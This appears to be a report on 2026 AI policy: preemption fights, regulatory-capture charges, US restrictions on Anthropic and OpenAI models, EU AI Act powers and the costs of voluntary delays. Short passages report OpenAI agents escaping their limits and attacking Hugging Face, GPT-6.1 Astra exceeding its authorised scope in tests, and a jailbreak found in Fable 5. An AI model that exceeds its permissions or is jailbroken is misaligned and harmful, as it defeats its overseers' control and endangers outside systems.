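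The longest dispute has been over whether federal law should override state laws on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the ban and that this had angered White House staff. Amodei publicly argued that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

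In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, defends a federal override of state laws, arguing that one state's laws shouldn't govern 300 million people who had no vote on them and that companies forced to comply will experiment less. Dean Ball, who now leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, proposed a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. In return, large developers would have to disclose how they test for serious risks, and existing liability for harm would remain.

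Anthropic has also supported state laws that require transparency. Amodei lists SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". In his November essay, Amodei also backed three federal bills on chips and China. OpenAI's position has changed more. Inc. Russia reports that in July 2026 OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of models and preferred checks by independent industry bodies. By September, according to Reuters, it was calling for mandatory national rules.

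The November 2026 elections made some federal AI law more likely. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks an AI bill could reach the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers hard to achieve. He expects more from measures that both parties already support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. When p0, the chance of restriction without any action by the developer, is already high, the developer gains more by lobbying to influence what the law contains than by lobbying against it.

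### Regulatory capture and the replies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, often by protecting established companies from newer ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups through state laws. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing and said the company had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would benefit everyone.

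The charge makes one claim about motive and another about effect. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti rejects the claim about motive. After years of reporting on technology companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei's concern was sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that suit them. According to Inc. Russia, Altman thinks some participants in the debate may, consciously or not, use real risks to argue for leaving control of the technology to a few companies.

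The claim about effect has a plausible mechanism, since many compliance costs don't grow with a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's $35 billion annual revenue, but 40 percent of a start-up's $50 million. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules made for developers that can afford large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and shut out everyone else. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei had no plan for keeping the regulators themselves in check. Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but didn't explain how they would work.

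Thresholds address much of the objection about start-ups, since a company that trains no frontier model would have nothing to comply with, but they help less when a company is about to become a frontier developer. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) makes a different argument, that Anthropic benefits from casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Anthropic sells access to closed ones. This is more persuasive than the complaint about compliance costs, because a safety rule that no open-weight model could meet would remove a cheaper competitor altogether, though the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the suspicion is unfounded.

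The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the public campaign amounts to regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas companies are debating AI rules in front of a public that largely distrusts them. His argument is weaker for the details of a bill, which few members of the public will read.

A company can also want a binding rule for selfish reasons other than excluding competitors. Anthropic's warning about other companies' accidents suggests one. In an invented example, each of three developers has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident, and any incident leads to a restriction that costs every developer 100. Precautions cost a developer 8 and reduce its own chance of causing an incident to 4 percent.

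| Who takes precautions | Chance of at least one incident | Expected loss per careful developer, including precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.1% | 27.1 (no precautions to pay for) |
| One developer | 22.2% | 30.2 |
| All three | 11.5% | 19.5 |

A developer that takes precautions alone loses about 3 units, because most of the danger comes from the other two developers. If all three take precautions, each gains 7.6 units. A voluntary agreement would fail, because a developer could save 8 units by dropping its precautions while adding only 5.5 to its expected loss. All three would therefore vote for a law requiring precautions, even if none of them cared about the public.

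Competition law is another reason to prefer a statute to a private agreement. US authorities may treat an agreement between rivals to restrict output as illegal collusion, and a joint slowdown could look much the same. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is written for lawyers facing this problem. Altman has said that the main difficulty is finding a way to slow down that neither closes the market to competitors nor looks like collusion among the leading developers.

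A company trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma and a company seeking protection from competitors would both lobby for regulation, so the content of their proposals is better evidence of motive. A company seeking protection would want rules that burden smaller rivals most, a single federal law that it could influence, and immunity from lawsuits once it complied. In his November essay, Amodei asked for rules that apply only at or near the frontier, for states to remain free to go further in most areas, and for companies to stay liable for harm even if they obey the regulations. Those requests are hard to explain as a bid for protection. Support for chip controls and suspicion of open-weight models are easier to explain that way, though they could also come from a sincere fear of misuse.

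Anthropic's private lobbying is harder to interpret. In October 2026, a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to UA.News, which cites Semafor, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would take precedence over state laws. Amodei's essay opposing a broad override of state laws came about a month later. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the original wording was a mistake, a concession to win votes, or what Anthropic had wanted.

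## Government restrictions on AI developers in 2026

The US government restricted AI developers at least four times between February and July 2026. Three of the restrictions applied to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Much of the public record comes from officials and company staff who spoke anonymously and contradicted one another, so the accounts are most reliable where a court ruling or a published document supports them.

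### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Federal contractors have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and Anthropic signed its first direct contract with the Pentagon in 2025. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* traces their dispute to talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

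In a meeting in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it didn't give way, he might invoke the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could therefore anticipate a restriction, but the likely damage was harder to foresee because the government had never applied the supply-chain risk label to a US business (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

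In a social-media post on 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each relying on a different statute. The Pentagon's stated reason was that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses technology it has acquired.

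Anthropic challenged the letters in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first statute was "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the designation. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had raised the company's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected this if given the chance.

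The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But it held that this statute covers a supplier's conduct regardless of motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling,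 but the Pentagon could still bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The designation put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, or about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The bigger danger was that contractors would drop Claude to protect their own military business. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. It is unclear how much Anthropic lost or how much of the Pentagon's work went to its rivals.

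### Wider access to Mythos

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it publicly. Anthropic soon proposed adding roughly 70 more. Administration officials told the company they opposed this on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's work, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg on 29 April.

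The White House did not back its objection with a legal order. Anthropic could have expected officials to take a position, since it had planned the rollout with US security agencies. It was also in a weak position to argue about security. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

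The government then relented and approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. But Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the longer list damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch.

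The original objection seems to have lasted less than six weeks. Some of the harm fell on the organisations that had to wait for Mythos, because they couldn't use it to find flaws in their own software. There is no sign that rivals gained much. OpenAI and Google were giving security researchers early access to their own models, but had started doing so for their own reasons.

### The June export controls

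On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic had little reason to expect an order that week to suspend access to Fable. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer that took the lack of objection as approval would have badly underestimated p, the chance of restriction.

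The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials.

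Senior officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to the Politico account in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Sources close to Anthropic say instead that the government called without earlier warning at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived, requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had taken both offline by 10 p.m.

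The US export control order covered only foreign users, but that included foreigners inside the country, because US export rules treat giving them technology as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it disrupted work inside the company, which a ban on sales would not have done. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

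Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

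Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June, but on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them. No court had ruled on the order, though Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

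Customers were without Fable for 19 days, about a fifth of a three-month lead. Anthropic would have lost about $3.5 billion if all its revenue, at the third-quarter rate, had stopped for that long. The real loss was probably far smaller because its other models stayed on sale. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, a problem that continued after the order ended.

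### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's rivals had 19 days without competition from Fable, but OpenAI couldn't make full use of them. Its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, were almost ready, and it had not planned to restrict them, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Techopedia reports, without naming a source, that Lutnick then called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Fable was still offline, so OpenAI had good reason to take such a warning seriously.

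On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limits. About 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Stack. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models. The administration approved customers case by case, and nobody outside it knew what criteria it used.

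OpenAI complied, but TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman said he disliked the government picking the customers, although he called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the models while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

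A rough calculation shows why OpenAI might comply. Suppose that ignoring the request would have risked an order like Anthropic's, which lasted 19 days, while complying delayed the launch by 13. If only the number of days matters, complying was better if the chance of an order was above 13/19, or 68 percent. But losing a model that customers already use probably harms a developer more than launching it late. If each day lost after launch does 1.5 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 46 percent. OpenAI couldn't have known either duration when it opened the preview. Anthropic's order had by then lasted two weeks and had no end date.

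Fable came back eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so each company lost some time to the other. The two separate restrictions therefore worked a little like a common rule for these close rivals, although nobody had designed them to and neither applied to any other developer.

### The four cases compared

| | Pentagon's terms | Wider Mythos access | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
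| Developer's action | Refused two military uses | Proposed about 70 more users | Released Fable publicly | Planned a public release |
| What it could expect | Designation, after an explicit threat | Some official view | Little trouble, since officials had not objected | An order if it refused |
| Government's stated reason | Suppliers should not limit lawful military use | Security and scarce computing power | A jailbreak that threatened national security | Risk of cyberattacks and misuse |
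| Escalation or retreat | Threat, federal ban, two designations | Objection, then approval of 111 users | Request, ultimatum, order, partial approval, removal | Request, testing, clearance |
| Duration | One designation blocked after weeks, the other in force in mid-November | Under six weeks | 18 days | 13 days |
| Measurable cost | Contract of up to $200 million at risk | Delay for about 70 organisations | 19 days without Fable, more harmless requests blocked | 13 days of general sales |
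| Court ruling | One for Anthropic, one for the Pentagon | None | None | None |
| Gain to rivals | Chance to win military work, of unknown size | None visible | Up to 19 days, little of it usable by OpenAI | Eight days for Fable |

A restriction's legal force poorly predicts how long it will delay or halt sales. The informal request to OpenAI delayed general sales for two-thirds as long as the binding order kept Fable off the market. A developer that expected almost no delay from informal requests would have been wrong by about two weeks. But the binding order was worse in other ways, because it interrupted use by existing customers and Anthropic's own staff.

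### Capability, conduct or political relations

One explanation is that the government restricted models because of their capabilities. An official told Axios in June that no other model was a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was the next model to be restricted. On this view, any developer that built a model that capable would have faced some restriction.

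But the jailbreak that prompted the June order produced results that Anthropic could also get from weaker models already on sale. The GPT-5.6 preview also held back Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI describes as about as good as GPT-5.5, which customers could already buy. Officials may have cared only about Sol, and OpenAI may have chosen to launch the series together. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit the explanation because it was about permitted uses.

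Officials mostly blamed Anthropic's conduct. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Anthropic's addition of 50 organisations to its Mythos list fits this explanation, as does the milder treatment of OpenAI, which did as officials asked.

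This evidence comes from people with a reason to justify what they had just done, and they dispute even simple facts. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes and no details, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a reasoned request.

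Political hostility is the best-supported explanation only for the Pentagon dispute, where a judge could read the government's internal documents. The June decision has had no such examination, and Sacks denied that it had anything to do with the Pentagon. Officials who had already punished a company for its criticism may have been quicker to believe the worst about its model, though that is only a guess. The administration also approved 111 Mythos users while the lawsuits were running and lifted the June controls in under three weeks, which is evidence against hostility as the motive.

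The GPT-5.6 case shows that the government doesn't need to be hostile to a developer to restrict it. Altman sat beside Trump at a G7 summit on 17 June while Amodei sat across the room, yet nine days later OpenAI's launch was under government control. The case can't show whether hostility makes a restriction harsher. OpenAI could have avoided an order because it had better relations with the government than Anthropic did, because it complied, or because it hadn't yet launched its model. The case also isn't independent of the June order, since officials who had just stopped Anthropic would have looked inconsistent if they had let a close rival launch freely.

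The last three models most plausibly drew the government's attention because of their capabilities, while the developers' conduct and perhaps politics affected how harshly it responded. If so, holding back a finished model with similar capabilities does less to avoid restriction than the June order suggests, because officials may ask for limits even before a public release. Cooperation would mainly lower the cost of the restriction, C in the decision rule. But this interpretation rests on only four decisions, which one administration made within five months.

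### Investigations after the summer's incidents

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the attack can't have caused the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

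Neither investigation had led to public charges or findings by early October. The investigations don't yet restrict what a developer may do, but they could lead to restrictions. The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising safeguards it doesn't have, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on such practices. Its settlements often bind a company for 20 years. A senator can demand documents and attract publicity but can't single-handedly restrict a company. For now, a developer under investigation has to pay lawyers, spend managers' time responding and risk having internal documents become public.

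An inquiry also gives officials information about unreleased models and past mistakes. That information could give them better grounds for a later restriction, or it could reassure those who had imagined something worse. A developer that treats every inquiry as bad news for its release plans is therefore assuming that the findings won't reassure officials.

### Published powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to the public, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

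The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $35 billion, the limit would be $1.05 billion. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

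In the United States, Anthropic received a letter that gave no details, and OpenAI had its customers approved one at a time. The voluntary pre-release review offered little guidance because nobody outside the administration knew how to pass it. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but that it should do so through a transparent and fair process set down in law.

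A predictable rule lets a developer fix a problem before it leads to a restriction. In an invented example, 30 percent of finished models would provoke a restriction costing 40 units. If the government publishes its test, the developer can run it first and repair a failing model for 5 units, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If the developer can't tell what will provoke officials, its expected cost is 0.3 × 40 = 12, even though the government objects to the same models.

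Unpredictability can also make a developer less careful. In the earlier calculation about an official's choice, doubling the developer's uncertainty made restriction more likely whatever the developer did, but a full release then added less to the probability of restriction. With the other numbers from the worked example, this smaller increase raises the advantage of full release over holding back from 2 units to 5.2. A government that acts unpredictably may therefore frighten developers without giving them much reason to change what they do.

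The clear advantage of case-by-case decisions is speed. Officials stopped Fable the day after they heard about the jailbreak. If the danger had been as serious as they feared, a long procedure would have left a dangerous model on sale. Published rules also give developers a reason to do only what the rules measure. In Qiu and colleagues' model of open-source exemptions, a developer makes its model just open enough to qualify. A rich company may even break a rule and pay the fine if the fine is capped.

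The AI Act lists the steps the European Commission can take and caps the fines, but developers still have to guess how likely each step is. The Commission can require new safeguards when its own evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and developers will learn what that phrase means only from its decisions. The cap on fines doesn't limit the sales a company would lose if the Commission withdrew its model from the market.

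### The releases that nobody restricted

The four American cases are public because something went wrong. Journalists have little to report about what officials thought of a release the government didn't restrict, so news reports can overstate how often restrictions occur. Suppose developers made 40 comparable releases in a year and the government restricted four, or 10 percent. If the press covered all four restrictions but described the government's part in only four of the other 36 releases, a researcher working from news reports would find eight cases and calculate a restriction rate of 50 percent.

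Looking only at the restricted models can also lead to the wrong explanation. Suppose three of the four restricted models had strong cyber skills, which makes capability look decisive. If only 10 of the 40 models had such skills, the government restricted 30 percent of them and 3 percent of the rest, so capability mattered a great deal. But if 30 of the 40 had them, it restricted 10 percent of both groups, and capability made no difference.

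The record also misses some restrictions. A company that quietly changes a launch after a phone call from an official may have no reason to tell anyone, and a release canceled for fear of a restriction is even harder to detect. If the 40 releases included eight such quiet requests, each causing a loss of 5 units, alongside the four public restrictions that caused losses of 40 units each, the rate of restriction would be 30 percent instead of 10. The average loss per restriction would fall from 40 units to about 17. The expected loss per release would be 5 units, close to the 4 units calculated from the public cases alone. A developer can therefore estimate its expected loss more accurately than either the chance of a restriction or the average loss from one, as long as it counts the same events in both.

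OpenAI began launching GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, in September. If officials allowed the launch without conditions, that would be evidence against the idea that capability alone brings restriction, whereas privately negotiated conditions would support it. Outsiders can't tell from the launch alone which happened.

Researchers would learn more from better records than from further study of the same four cases. The US government could publish every pre-release review, including those that ended in approval. The EU's AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which should eventually let researchers compare the models the Commission restricts with those it does not.

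## Voluntary delays and what they cost

Developers sometimes hold a model back when no official has asked them to. The sales and the lead over competitors that they lose by waiting are hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

### GPT-2, the first Claude and Google's chatbots

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, and reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI sold nothing based on GPT-2, so it gave up little revenue by waiting. Its final report discussed misuse and detection but did not estimate the cost of the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the concern highly reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 proved harmless.

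Anthropic trained its first Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began selling Claude once public models had narrowed the gap. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. Amodei later told Time that he suspected waiting had been the right decision, though not a clear-cut one. He has since said that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

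Google also had conversational models before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Google executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that the company had invested too little and had been too scared to show people a chatbot that says dumb things. Hurrying was also expensive. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after an advertisement for its new chatbot contained an error.

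A delay can set a company back just as much whatever its motive. Google delayed its chatbot to protect its reputation and Anthropic delayed its own to avoid starting a race, and both ended up behind OpenAI in chatbots.

### The delays of 2026

The table leaves out OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, because the government had asked for it.

| Delay | When | Stated reason | What rivals released meanwhile | Developer's estimate of the cost |
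|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos off general sale | February to June | Cyber safeguards were not ready | Meta's Muse Spark | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses training | Two weeks in August, and again from late September | Agents had escaped their limits | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 models | None found |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Gemini 4 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | None found |
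| Google limits access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | Unclear | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | None found |
| Anthropic postpones its next training run | November to January | Protection against theft, and alignment | Gemini 4 Neon | At least six weeks of a short lead |

### The withholding of Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public between February and June because it was so good at hacking. Mowshowitz explains that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling its weaker models and gave selected partners $100 million in usage credits.

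The size of the lead Anthropic was giving up depends on the test. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026), Mythos scored 77.8 on a difficult software engineering test, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But on graduate-level science questions, Mythos scored 94.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models on a broad index, though the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the analysis is meaningful. Muse Spark, which Meta released the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, ranked below models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling.

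Amodei made the claim about the lost lead in a post on X on 21 October, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine actions that made Anthropic look like a company racing to superintelligence, and Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost it commercially. He hedged the claim in the wording Constantin quotes, saying Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead. The statement gives no exact number of months and no revenue figure. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), says Anthropic gave up a full four-month lead, which is more than he claimed. Some of the time between February and June would also have gone on ordinary testing.

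Release dates give a rough estimate of how much of its lead Anthropic lost by waiting. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July. If the two companies' models were comparable, an April launch would have given Anthropic 93 days without a public rival instead of 30. The wait used up about two-thirds of the lead, which fits Amodei's wording. The government's export controls then took up 19 of the remaining 30 days. This estimate assumes that OpenAI would not have released GPT-5.6 sooner if Anthropic had launched in April.

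Amodei argues that the delay also gave companies time to prepare before AI with strong hacking skills became widely available. In October, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders who got Mythos in April therefore had about six months to repair their software before a model of similar skill was available from another company.

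### OpenAI's pauses and Google's limited launch

OpenAI's delays followed several incidents in which its agents got past the limits set for them and reached outside systems. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This later stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting that run, it began launching GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model. Outsiders can't tell whether the August pause delayed that launch.

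By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on training, testing and any tool use for its most capable models, so work on weaker models could continue. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India link this pause to different incidents. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

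Rivals released new models in those weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

OpenAI stopped only part of its training for two weeks in August. Stopping all progress for that long would have used up about 15 percent of a three-month lead. Shelving the model might have set OpenAI back more, since rivals faced little competition from it in October. But it might also have set OpenAI back very little, because businesses hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions, so shelving one is partly ordinary quality control.

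Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon less severely. When it announced the model on 30 September, it initially limited access to some users, according to Business Today. A staged release is weak evidence of caution, because companies also limit launches to manage demand. Google released Gemini 4 models in quick succession, which suggests that any sales it gave up mattered little to its competitive position. The company also did not sound as if it was slowing down. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

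### Anthropic's next training run

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, he called the delay a precaution and denied that an incident, or even a credible suspicion of one, had led to it.

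The change within Anthropic seems substantial. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A staff transfer on that scale would be harder to fake than a scheduled date, because employees would know whether it had happened.

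Much other work continued, including smaller research projects that Amodei concedes will make up for some of the delay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale on 9 November. Anthropic postponed the general release of some more advanced models until it could detect misuse better, and it limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic can use these to keep improving its products for some time before customers notice that the next training run started late.

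The revenue at stake is large because customers move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. At the third-quarter rate, such models earn about $1 billion a week. If the delay left customers with an older model for six weeks and they spent 10 percent less on it (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about $620 million. The same article cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay is equal to about a third of that gap.

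Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers whether or not it trains anything on them. If customers want more than it can supply, it can use the chips left idle by the delay to serve them, and the delay then costs less than the calculation implies.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build its successors, but only if the model advances the frontier. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

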